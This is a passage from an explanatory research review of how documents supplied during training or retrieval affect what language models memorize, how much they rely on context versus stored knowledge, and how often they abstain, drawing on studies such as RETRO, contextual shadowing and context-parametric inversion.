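The best training window also depended on the length of the test items. Sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, average 28 tokens, and models predicted them best after training with a 512-token window. For passages averaging 88 tokens the best window was 2,048 tokens, and for passages averaging 504 tokens it was 8,192. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a model may do poorly on short questions because it has rarely had to predict from short inputs, whether or not the extra text in training contained useful facts.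 With a 512-token window, half of all training predictions have fewer than 256 tokens of text before them, compared with fewer than 1% with a 32,000-token window.

Evidence from web text also suggests that useful context is not the whole explanation. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to one billion parameters and found that shorter windows gave better average scores on standard benchmarks, whether they filled the window with related documents or random ones. Random documents rarely contain facts that help to predict the next one, so the hypothesis of Uzunoglu and colleagues gives little reason to expect longer windows of random documents to lower scores. Zhu and colleagues improved scores by widening the window gradually during training. A one-billion-parameter model that started with a window of 32 tokens and ended with 8,192 averaged 50.0 on the benchmarks,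 compared with 46.3 for one that had the full window throughout.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain the rise and fall by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = lowest loss possible with that much context + loss from imperfect learning

More context lowers the first term because it carries more information about the next word. It raises the second because the best way to use a long input is more complicated and takes more data to learn. The best window length balances these two effects, and it should grow with the amount of training data. Shi and colleagues found this in small models trained on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. Their account doesn't require the model to shift from relying on stored knowledge to relying on context. Repeating the book experiment with much more data would help test their account, because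 the peak should move to a longer window if they are right.

Other explanations apply to models that start with a short window and get a longer one later. Uzunoglu and colleagues motivate their hypothesis with released models of this kind, including Phi-3 and OLMo 3, whose long-window versions scored significantly worse than the short-window versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, attribute such losses to changes in the model's internal representations and to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. When they replaced half of the long training texts with short ones, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 70.7% to 72.8%. These effects may explain much of the Phi-3 and OLMo 3 results, but not the decline in the book experiment, where the models had no earlier short-window training to forget.

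Uzunoglu and colleagues also cite *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which found that models get too little practice connecting words that are far apart. In a window of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 5% of the word pairs in the training data were at least 1,536 tokens apart. This helps explain why models miss facts at the far end of a long input. It doesn't explain worse answers to short questions, because for the same amount of text, window length hardly changes how often a model connects nearby words.

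The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis than the pretraining experiment, because only the fine-tuning experiment varied how useful the context was while keeping its length nearly constant.

### Why a model can store less

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a result about the least a model needs to store. They treat the facts or rules behind the data as an unknown, τ, and measure how much the weights W reveal about it. This quantity is the mutual information I(W; τ), the reduction in uncertainty about τ that comes from seeing the weights. For a context of size k and a permitted average error ρ, they define

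Iₖ(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that achieves an average error of at most ρ

Suppose the company's carry-over allowance is equally likely to be any of eight values. A model that always gives the right value without seeing the handbook page must store log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the allowance in its weights. If the page is in its input, it needs to store none, because it can read the value there. The skill of reading a page is not included in this total, since it doesn't depend on which value is true.

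The proposition states that if m is a longer context than k, then Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ). The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any model that reaches the permitted error with the shorter context.
2. Give it the longer context, which contains the shorter one, and have it ignore the extra text.
3. Its answers, error and weights are all unchanged, so it also qualifies as a solution for the longer context.
4. Every solution for the shorter context is therefore available for the longer one, along with any that use the extra text. Adding options cannot raise a minimum.

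This result describes what is possible. The sign is "less than or equal to", so the minimum may not fall, and it won't if the extra text is useless. The proof also gives no reason to think that training finds the solution that stores the least. In the leave example, a model that reads the page and also holds all 3 bits in its weights satisfies the same limit on error.

Models sometimes memorize information they could have read from the context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes small models trained on sequences that always contained a labelled example sufficient to solve the task. The models used the example at first, but with much longer training they gradually switched to answering from their weights, even though the training loss was already falling. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues,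 2024) analyzes a simplified model that chooses between the two kinds of prediction, and identifies conditions under which use of the context appears and later fades. The Qwen3 experiment measured context reliance after five passes over the data, so the results might be different after fifty.

### Tasks that do and do not create dependence

Uzunoglu and colleagues studied when dependence develops by training tiny models (0.3 to 7.5 million parameters) on four artificial tasks. Each input contained worked examples of a rule, followed by a new case to solve. They varied the number of examples and measured how much accuracy differed between correct examples and examples that consistently followed a wrong rule.

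More useful context in training does not always make a model dependent on it. The gap grew steadily with more examples on two of the tasks, operations on strings of bits and rearrangements of letters. It did not change on arithmetic with digits that wrap around after nine. On a Caesar cipher, which shifts every digit by the same amount, it changed only at the largest number of examples.

The authors suggest that dependence develops when the examples offer an easier solution than learning the rule. As evidence, they found that on the bit and letter tasks, but not on the other two, the average gradient size during training fell significantly as examples were added. They treat smaller gradients as a sign of a simpler solution. However, gradients also shrink whenever the context makes the right answer more probable, as in the earlier arithmetic for a single token. The measure may therefore show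 only that the examples helped, which the accuracy gap already suggests. Four tasks are also too few to show that an easier solution causes the dependence.

### Feed-forward layers and attention

Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Earlier research links feed-forward networks to storing facts and attention to finding information in the input. If useful context reduces the pressure to store facts, training should update the feed-forward networks less relative to attention.

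Uzunoglu and colleagues measured this as the size of the feed-forward gradient divided by the size of the attention gradient. In fine-tuning, the ratio was lower with eight relevant documents than with no documents in all 20 combinations of model and subject, and the difference was significant in 19. In pretraining, the ratio fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 each time the window doubled. The fine-tuning baseline had no documents, however, so the shift could come from having any extra text to attend to. Comparing eight relevant documents with eight irrelevant ones would have isolated the effect of relevance.

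A second experiment fine-tuned three models on eight relevant documents, updating either only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights. The table shows how many points higher or lower the attention-only version scored.

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| 1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| 4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

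The differences with documents were all significant, so the choice of which part to train affects how much the model follows its context. The closed-book differences were smaller, and only the 4B model's was significant. Models tuned on relevant documents also attended more to such documents at test time, mainly in the middle layers, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

Other studies support a looser division between attention and feed-forward layers. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a model with 160 million parameters. When a passage recurred once in every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention still memorized about 80% as many tokens as a fully trainable one, and the paper concludes that memorization requires training the feed-forward layers. But those layers held 35% of the model's weights and attention only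 17%, so part of the difference could be due to capacity. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also finds that feed-forward layers do most of the memorizing, but that trainable attention adds to it. Storage rose from 2.25 to 2.98 bits per parameter when the model could also learn where to attend.

Developers might be able to limit how much a model relies on its documents by training only the feed-forward layers. In these three models, doing so lowered scores by 2 to 9 points when the documents were right and raised them by 6 to 12 points when the documents were wrong, so it would help overall only if misleading documents were fairly common.

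## Facts shown before the answer, and retrieval switched off

The experiment with eight documents could not show whether models store facts from their training examples. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tested this with invented facts that no model could already know. When the fact appeared in the conversation before each training answer, the models learned almost nothing they could use later when the fact wasn't shown.

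### Learning an invented fact

The dataset has 75 invented news items on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions that depend on it, 375 in all. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. One of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is, with the options 7, 28, 12 and 24. The answer is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28, but a model that has never seen the definition can only guess from the name.

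Park and colleagues used six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news item was in the input. After being fine-tuned to repeat the item when a user asked about its topic, the models scored far lower on questions asked without the item in the input. Self-QA, a three-step method, worked much better.

1. The model reads the item and writes ten questions about it, one after another.
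2. In a new conversation, the model gets the item and one of the questions. It writes an answer, with an instruction to act as if it already knew the news.
3. The researchers remove the item and fine-tune the model on the question and answer alone.

For addiplication, a pair might consist of a question about the value at 2 and 5 and an answer showing that (2 + 5) · 5 = 35. Training made four passes over a set of 1,024 conversations per item. In this setup, the news item is privileged context. On mathematics and coding, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had when given the news item. The gains in the other three fields were smaller.

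Park and colleagues then put the news item back by inserting, before each question and answer, a short exchange in which the assistant states the news, so the definition of addiplication now came just before the worked example. Closed-book learning almost vanished, an effect they call contextual shadowing. They found it at every model size they tested, and also when they replaced the question-answer pairs with paraphrases of the news or discussions of its implications.

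The exact size of the effect is hard to state because the paper plots these scores without giving numbers. For each training run, it reports the best of eleven checkpoints, including the model before any tuning, so a reported score can't fall below the untuned model's even if training with the prefix did harm. The test also required the model to answer with one of four letters, so it doesn't measure whether a shadowed model would say that it doesn't know what addiplication is.

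### Which words carried the loss

Park and colleagues explain shadowing by arguing that a model learns little from an answer it can already predict, which is also the reasoning behind the gradient arithmetic for the leave question. The Self-QA answers reason step by step, and much of the useful training signal probably comes from the words that state the formula. With the prefix, the model can copy those words from the previous turn.

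The model was also trained on the definition itself. According to the appendix, training computed the loss on all of the assistant's turns, and in the prefixed format one of those turns is the news item. The model was therefore trained to state the definition up to 4,096 times, with nothing earlier in the conversation to copy it from. Afterwards it failed to use the definition to answer a question. It could probably still recite the definition, although the paper does not report testing this.

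This suggests that shadowing is partly a failure to retrieve a stored fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives evidence that such failures occur. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", then asked for the capital in a different form. The model answered correctly 2.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when they trained on the same sentences while shifting the model's internal state toward the one that a different way of asking produces. A random shift gave 10.0%. Since the training text was the same, the low score without the shift came from how the model had learned the facts, not from a lack of exposure to them.

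Conversations in the prefixed format also never began with a question, whereas those in the test did. The unfamiliar format could explain some of the drop, as it could in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Putting an unrelated news item before each pair would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of the helpful context, since it keeps the format but removes the help.

Park and colleagues also found that, in most runs, a model got worse at answering with the news in its input as it got better at answering from its weights. They call this decline the curse of overexposure and do not identify its cause. Longer training often repaired it.

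The company's leave dataset resembles the prefixed format, with the handbook page in place of the news item. The page would normally be part of the user's input, and this kind of training computes no loss on that input. Training would therefore put even less pressure on the assistant to store the five-day rule than it put on the Qwen models to store addiplication.

### RETRO with retrieval off

Earlier models that used retrieval throughout pretraining seemed to lose much less performance when it was switched off. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search finds similar passages in a large database (two during training). A small encoder processes these passages, and the main model uses the result to predict the next chunk. The loss covers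 only the document, not the retrieved passages.

The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters. When the researchers turned retrieval off, the RETRO models predicted web text only slightly worse than ordinary models trained without retrieval. The paper shows this as a curve and describes the degradation as limited.

That measure averages over every token, and most tokens don't carry facts that a model would have to look up. If one token in fifty carried such a fact and the loss on those tokens rose by 1.0, the average loss would rise by only 0.02. A closed-book test would be more informative, but the paper gives no Natural Questions score for RETRO with retrieval off. It reports 30.4% correct for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model without documents and 45.5% for RETRO using retrieved passages.

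RETRO may also have lost little because its passages seldom contained the exact words it had to predict. The researchers removed any passage from the same document as the training text. Results on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, suggest how much this matters. An ordinary model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 21.53. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered it to 18.46, and retrieval from the full collection, some of which overlapped with the test articles, lowered it to 3.21. These are reductions in loss of 5% and 62%. If the passages in pretraining were mostly on related topics but did not contain the answer, training would still have pushed the model to store facts almost as strongly as it would have without retrieval. This is an inference, because the paper does not report how often a training passage contained the answer.

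Two printed samples show what RETRO wrote without retrieval. Given an opening about beavers, it drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. Given the first lines of *Hamlet*, it invented dialogue in the right format and ended up repeating "Approach me not". With retrieval, it reproduced the play. The invented scene is a confabulation of sorts, but the samples only compare RETRO with and without retrieval, and an ordinary model might have invented a scene too.

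One variant of RETRO loses nothing when retrieval is off. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of an ordinary pretrained model and trained only the added retrieval parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. Switching those parts off therefore restores the original model exactly. A developer could do the same to add retrieval without risking closed-book recall, although the frozen model cannot learn new facts.

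### InstructRetro without its encoder

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *InstructRetro*, applied the same architecture to a much larger model and left all the weights trainable. They began with a 43-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion more with retrieval. A control model trained on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval. Both models then went through instruction tuning with the retrieval encoder off.

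The model scored slightly higher with its encoder removed than with it on in all eight tests of short answers and reading comprehension. The scores averaged 64.8 without the encoder, 64.4 with it and 61.0 for the control. These results don't show whether retrieval in pretraining harms recall, because the tests were not closed-book. Even without the encoder, the model's prompt contained five retrieved passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the supplied text for the other six tests.

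The individual scores suggest that retrieval in pretraining mainly improved reading. Without the encoder, the model beat the control by 3.0 to 6.1 points on the six tests that supply a passage to read. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where a model can also draw on what it remembers, its leads were 1.9 and 0.2 points.

These results are also weak evidence about abstention. InstructRetro led the control by 4.9 points on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that its passages do not answer. But it also led by 4.7 points on SQuAD 1.1, which has no such questions, so better reading comprehension is enough to explain both leads.

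### Keeping facts out of the weights on purpose

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, aim to build models that store facts only weakly. Their large memory language models, renamed limited memory language models in a later version of the title, look facts up in a database while they write. The owner can correct or delete a fact by editing the database.

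To build the training data, the researchers used GPT-4o to mark facts in a small set of passages, then trained a smaller model to mark them in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact becomes an entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. The result is a database of 54.6 million entries. In the training text, a lookup comes just before the fact it concerns:

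| Part of the text | Content | Carries loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Query | Napoleon, birth date | Yes |
| Returned value | August 15, 1769 | No |
| Original sentence, continued | August 15, 1769 | Yes |

The date appears twice, and the loss covers only the second appearance. By then the model can copy the date, so training does little to make the model store it. The model would have to recall the date only at the first appearance, which the loss excludes. The design therefore relies on the same mechanism as contextual shadowing, but it also removes the pressure to memorize that remains in the prefixed news format, where the loss covers the first statement of the fact.

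A test with made-up authors supports this account. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with ordinary loss, it quickly got better at predicting the returned values. When they excluded those values from the loss, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training. In a related experiment, they deleted the entries for 5% of the questions about these authors. Afterward, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on the deleted facts.

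### Removing the database

The researchers trained four small models from scratch, each with an ordinary counterpart trained on the same Wikipedia text without lookups. They then turned the database off. Each table cell gives the score on T-REx, where the model completes a factual statement, followed by FactScore, the percentage of facts in a generated biography that a reference source supports.

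| Model | Ordinary | Database off | Database on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 41.2 / 10.7 | 32.0 / 14.9 | 54.6 / 20.6 |
| Llama 2 style, 176M | 46.3 / 10.1 | 34.9 / 11.3 | 54.1 / 30.6 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 44.9 / 14.4 | 36.4 / 10.4 | 58.7 / 23.9 |
| Llama 2 style, 382M | 52.0 / 14.0 | 38.5 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 31.9 |

On T-REx, the models without their database scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the ordinary ones, which is a clear loss of recall, but they still kept about three quarters of the ordinary models' score. Some of that remaining score probably comes from guessing. In one item, the model has to give the word after "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and it could say "actor" without having heard of him. The annotation also missed some facts, which the models could then learn in the usual way.

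The result is different for the biographies, scored with FactScore. Only two of the four models scored below the ordinary models without the database, although Zhao and colleagues write that scores without it often do. Both groups averaged about 12%, so losing the database removed the advantage it had given but did not, on average, make the biographies less accurate than those of models that never had one.

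A score of 12% also means that most of the models' claims were unsupported. They wrote biographies anyway, which is closer to confabulating than to abstaining. The ordinary models did the same, and one described the footballer Ko Itakura as an ancient Japanese settlement. None of these models was trained to decline requests, so the result does not show that lookups made them less honest. The paper does not report how often they abstained.

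The researchers also did not train the models for a failed lookup. If no database entry is similar enough to the query when the model writes a biography, the system inserts the word "unknown" and the model continues. Because the model learned to copy whatever the database returns, it might write "unknown", a crude form of abstention, or it might ignore the word and invent a value. The researchers left this case to future work.

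A few lookups in the printed samples went wrong in another way. In its biography of Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model queried the database for the year he joined a club, got back the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and wrote 2013. The 176-million-parameter model also received the club's name where its sentence needed a date, and wrote July 30, 2015. At least one of these dates is wrong, and neither came from the lookup. This is only one biography, but in it both models filled the gap with a specific date when retrieval returned something unusable.

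### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, and the measurements differ too.

| Design | Does the context give the fact? | Does the fact's first appearance carry loss? | Did the model know it already? | Result without the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item before each pair | Always | Yes, as a statement | No | Almost no closed-book learning |
| RETRO | Sometimes | Yes, unless an earlier passage gave it | No, trained from scratch | Slightly worse text prediction |
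| InstructRetro | Sometimes | Yes, unless an earlier passage gave it | Often | No loss, but passages stayed in the prompt |
| Large memory models | At every marked fact | No | No, trained from scratch | Weaker recall, similar biographies |

The contrast between RETRO and the news experiment is most plausibly due to how often the context states the exact fact. A model given a related passage still has to predict most of the fact, while a stated definition leaves it almost nothing to predict. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) fits this explanation. It fine-tuned models with a context placed before the training text and found that they still learned the facts but learned less about the general statistics of the text. Context seems to weaken learning only for what it helps the model predict. But no experiment has varied how often retrieved passages contain the answer while keeping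 the rest of the RETRO setup fixed.

The role of the loss is the only factor that has had a nearly controlled test, in the experiment with made-up authors. Excluding the returned value from the loss kept that value out of the weights. But including the first statement of a fact in the loss is not enough to make the fact useful, because the prefixed news items were included and the models still could not answer questions about them.

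Prior knowledge probably kept InstructRetro from depending on retrieval. Only 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion training tokens came with retrieval, so it had learned most common facts before retrieval was added. This is also an inference, because the paper doesn't report the same retrieval training on a model that lacked those facts, or closed-book tests of either version.

### Pretraining with search in 2026

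*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) treats RETRO and similar systems as a sign that retrieval can move knowledge out of a model's parameters and into external memory. But RETRO performs only slightly worse with retrieval off, which suggests that less knowledge moved than the paper implies. Newer designs should move more, because they choose retrieved text for its usefulness.

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, inserted web searches into ordinary training documents. A small model picked the places where a search would help and wrote the queries. A filter then estimated each result's relevance from the number of words it shared with the text that followed. As in the large memory models, the loss covered the document and the queries but not the results. The researchers trained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

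With search, the 1.4-billion-parameter version matched or beat an ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computing. After fine-tuning on search examples, the search-trained models were also more likely than ordinary ones to follow search results that contradict established facts. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for fine-tuning with passages.

Every answer in these question-answering tests begins with a search, so the tests measure how well the models use search results, not how well they recall facts. The design is likely to weaken recall for two reasons. The filter favors results that reveal the next words, which should produce shadowing. The models also processed less ordinary text than the comparison models, because queries and results took up about 36% of their tokens, while the comparison models used that computation for more documents. A test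 with search off would need to separate these two causes.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on honesty in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, using a more drastic method. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the pretraining text with labels such as PERSON184. A model trained on this text can learn how biographies work without learning anything about a particular person. Its closed-book accuracy was close to that of random guessing. At test time, the system replaces names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

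The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same text with the names left in. Both kinds received passages from a Wikipedia search, which sometimes failed to find the answer.

| Test | Score, ordinary to knowledgeless | Abstained, ordinary to knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 79.6 to 84.2 | 13% to 20% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 to 44.9 | 11% to 19% |
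| TriviaQA | 52.8 to 63.4 | 10% to 17% |

The knowledgeless models abstained more and scored higher, so they must have given fewer wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 53% to 36% if the score counts every question, or from 57% to 45% if it counts only those the model answered. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. A model with few facts in its weights can therefore be more honest than an ordinary one when its documents are poor.

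Context-augmented training may not have the same effect. Cohen and colleagues removed the names altogether, whereas a model trained with documents still learns many facts and may not be able to distinguish them from facts it hasn't learned. They also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, which may account for some of the abstention. The models always had passages to read in this test, so it covers insufficient context but not searches that return nothing.

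## When the training context repeats what the model already knows

In most experiments so far, training with supporting context made models follow their documents more closely. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models can also come to rely less on context during training, even when every example includes a passage that contains the answer. They attribute this to examples whose context repeats what the model already knows.

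### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B for up to two passes over one of three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat or Alpaca). Every 50 steps they tested each model on knowledge conflicts. When Llama 2 trained on TULU, the share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%.

Over the same run, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of them was SQuAD, whose passages contain the answers, so the model had not simply become worse at reading. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. The pattern appeared in all three models and on all three datasets, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced it.

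The researchers assembled three conflict test sets of their own because earlier tests had two flaws. Software that swapped names in a passage often missed some of them, leaving text that contradicted itself. Passages written by a language model were coherent but tended to give the answer near the start, which made the test too easy.

| Set | Construction | Example | Answer from context | Answer from memory |
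|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Lives of 500 real people in a fixed structure, with names swapped by code | Leonardo's life story under another name, then a question about who made the *Mona Lisa* | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| World facts | 400 questions on passages by ChatGPT, with answers in varied positions | An earthquake in 2030 forces Afghanistan to move its capital | Herat | Kabul |
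| Quotes | An existing test of resistance to famous phrases | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | heavy | fonder |

On the world facts, Llama 2 followed the context 40% of the time at first and almost 90% of the time before the decline began. On the quotes, the rate rose from 40% to 70%. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

### Necessary and redundant context

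Suppose a training passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks what instrument Emmy played. The model has never heard of Emmy, so it needs the context to answer. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, a pretrained model can answer without the passage, so the context is redundant. Goyal and colleagues separate the two cases by the perplexity of the correct response when the context is missing, which is high for Emmy and low for Einstein.

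Context can also become redundant partway through a response. If the context names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers, the first name reveals the country. During training, the model predicts each token from the context and the correct earlier tokens, so it can produce the other four names from memory. If the task is instead to rank players from a table of scores, every name depends on the table.

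The researchers tested two simpler explanations for the fall in reliance, using Llama 2 and Alpaca. The first was that the model had memorized facts in training that contradicted the test passages. They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, then tested the model on passages with false capitals, but reliance still fell. The second was that too few training examples came with context. Reliance also fell when they trained only on the roughly 30% that did, and even when they trained on SQuAD, where the model could copy every answer from the passage.

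Removing the quarter of Alpaca examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the context nearly eliminated the fall. The same filter on SQuAD eliminated it completely. The smaller dataset is unlikely to be the reason, since the context-only version of Alpaca was much smaller still and did not help. But the filter lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

### Why training reverses direction

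At the start of training, the model does not yet use the passage well, so necessary-context examples have a high loss. They supply most of the gradient, which moves attention toward the context. As their loss shrinks, redundant-context examples supply more of the gradient. The model can lower the loss on those by using its memory, so attention moves back.

Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context such as "Bangkok", a subject such as "Thailand" and a relation such as "capital". The subject stands for what the model remembers, because its token contributes to the score of the answer learned in pretraining. Under the paper's assumptions, the score of the right answer is

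score = a · C + (1 − a) · S

where a is the share of attention on the context, C is the score that the context alone would give, and S is the score that the subject alone would give. The paper's gradient then simplifies so that each training example pushes attention toward the context in proportion to

a (1 − a) · (C − S) · (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the right answer. The last factor is the gradient size from the leave example. The sign depends on C − S, which is positive when the context is necessary and negative when memory is the better predictor.

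A made-up case shows how the balance can reverse. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of necessary-context and redundant examples. The context alone would give the right answer a probability of 0.4, while memory alone would give it 0.05 in the necessary-context examples and 0.99 in the redundant ones. The table leaves out the factor a (1 − a), which affects both equally.

| Attention on the context | p, necessary context | p, redundant context | Push toward context | Push toward memory |
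|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

At first, the examples about people like Emmy affect training about four times as strongly as those about people like Einstein. Once most of the model's attention is on the context, it does worse on facts it already knew, and the examples about those facts affect training more strongly.

The proof covers only the first two training steps, with a suitable learning rate, and assumes that memory predicts a known answer better than the passage does. If the model could copy from the passage as reliably, C − S would be zero and attention would not shift back. The theory therefore explains how the reversal can happen, but not why it happens in a large model that reads SQuAD passages well. Average attention to the context did rise and then fall when Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, but the researchers do not claim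 that this caused the change in answers.

Adding questions to the training data that the model can already answer without context pushes it further toward relying on memory. If the weights that store facts can change, even a single training step makes the subject more predictive of an answer that previously only the context supplied. Necessary context can therefore become redundant as the model memorizes its training set. This fits the small models described earlier that switched from relying on their context to relying on their weights over long training.

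### Limited gains from the remedies

Filtering works only when a dataset keeps the context separate from the question, and many instruction datasets do not. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tried adding passages with swapped names, so that the model's memory would give the wrong answer during training. When they added one such example for every ten in Alpaca, the model followed false biographies more often, but it did no better on the quotes, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% of these examples to TULU left SQuAD accuracy almost unchanged but barely slowed the decline in reliance on context.

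They also tried updating only the query and key weights, which determine where the model attends. This helped on the world facts but not on the biographies or quotes, and could lower benchmark scores. Similar attention-only training by Uzunoglu and colleagues also made models follow their documents more.

Newer work finds larger gains, mostly on tests that resemble the training data. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, started from an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it with passages that contradicted facts the model had already learned. Among responses that gave either the passage's answer or the learned one, 55.8% followed the passage. Fine-tuning mostly on conflict examples raised this rate to 62.0%, though fine-tuning without conflicts also raised it to 58.3%. Direct preference optimization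 (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another, raised it to 64.6%. On questions like those in its own training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

Five reinforcement-learning recipes raised the rate by at most 3.6 points, but four did not directly reward following the passage over memory. Gupta and Gupta also identified a direction in the starting model's internal states that distinguishes following the passage from following memory. Subtracting that direction from the tuned models removed much of the gains from conflict training and DPO. The training seems mainly to have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

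### Chat templates and an indicator token

In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues studied a loss of context awareness that does not involve false information. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in long unrelated text, then asked the model for it and measured how many of the sentence's key words the model produced. They tested eight open models before and after the models' developers instruction-tuned them.

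Most of the tuned models did worse, but mainly when the input used a chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. In the clearest case, a model with a 32,000-token window recovered 100% of the key words before tuning. The tuned version could still find the sentence, recovering 99.3% without the template, but it recovered only 84.7% with it. Some models were exceptions, including one with a 128,000-token window that improved from 86.9% to 95.6% with the template.

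With a template, the models attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Forcing Llama 2 13B's attention back toward the user's text raised recovery from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below its 95.8% without a template. This change slightly lowered the score on DROP, a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a passage.

Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute the habit to training examples whose responses barely depend on what the user supplied. To find examples that do depend on it, they measured how much attention a tuned TinyLlama model gave to the user's text while processing each response, using the attention head that attended to it most. At the threshold they chose, only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. This measure is less direct than the perplexity filter, because a model can attend to text it does not need.

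Their remedy keeps every example but adds a special indicator token to the context-dependent instructions, so the model can learn to attend closely to the user's text when the token is present. Users then add the token to questions that need this close attention. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the indicator method for four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. MT-Bench rates general helpfulness out of ten.

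| Model and dataset | Key words recovered (%) | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ShareGPT | 33.8 to 70.1 | 76.8 to 79.1 | 6.49 to 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, WizardLM | 73.8 to 92.5 | 82.9 to 83.1 | 5.78 to 6.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, ShareGPT | 89.6 to 94.0 | 83.1 to 84.8 | 7.44 to 7.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraChat | 100.0 to 100.0 | 85.1 to 86.3 | 7.24 to 6.85 |

SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations, by 1.6 points on average. MT-Bench scores rose in six and fell in three. Every test of these models included the indicator, so the scores do not show whether the models read less accurately than ordinary ones when a user leaves it out. The researchers also removed refusals from ShareGPT and WizardLM before training, to keep the models from refusing too often. That may have taught the models to answer more readily when they should abstain, but the tests did not measure this.

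### Whether resisting false context is a fault

A model that answers "Leonardo da Vinci" after reading that Enrico Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa* is less clearly wrong than one that fails to find a sentence. *Rewired or Gated?* argues that rejecting a brief, unsupported falsehood is the right response. The table shows how often the study's three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions each followed a false statement.

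| Model | One-sentence claim, pretrained to tuned | Coherent passage, pretrained to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% to 26.3% | 98.3% to 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% to 22.0% | 100.0% to 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% to 36.9% | 99.7% to 99.2% |

The difference between the columns weakens the case that the tuned models use good judgment. They followed most of the coherent passages, even though these contained no real evidence. One passage cited an invented government website to support the claim that Tokyo is the capital of Russia. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly found that four of five models followed a single supplied context at least 94% of the time, whether its wording was tentative or certain.

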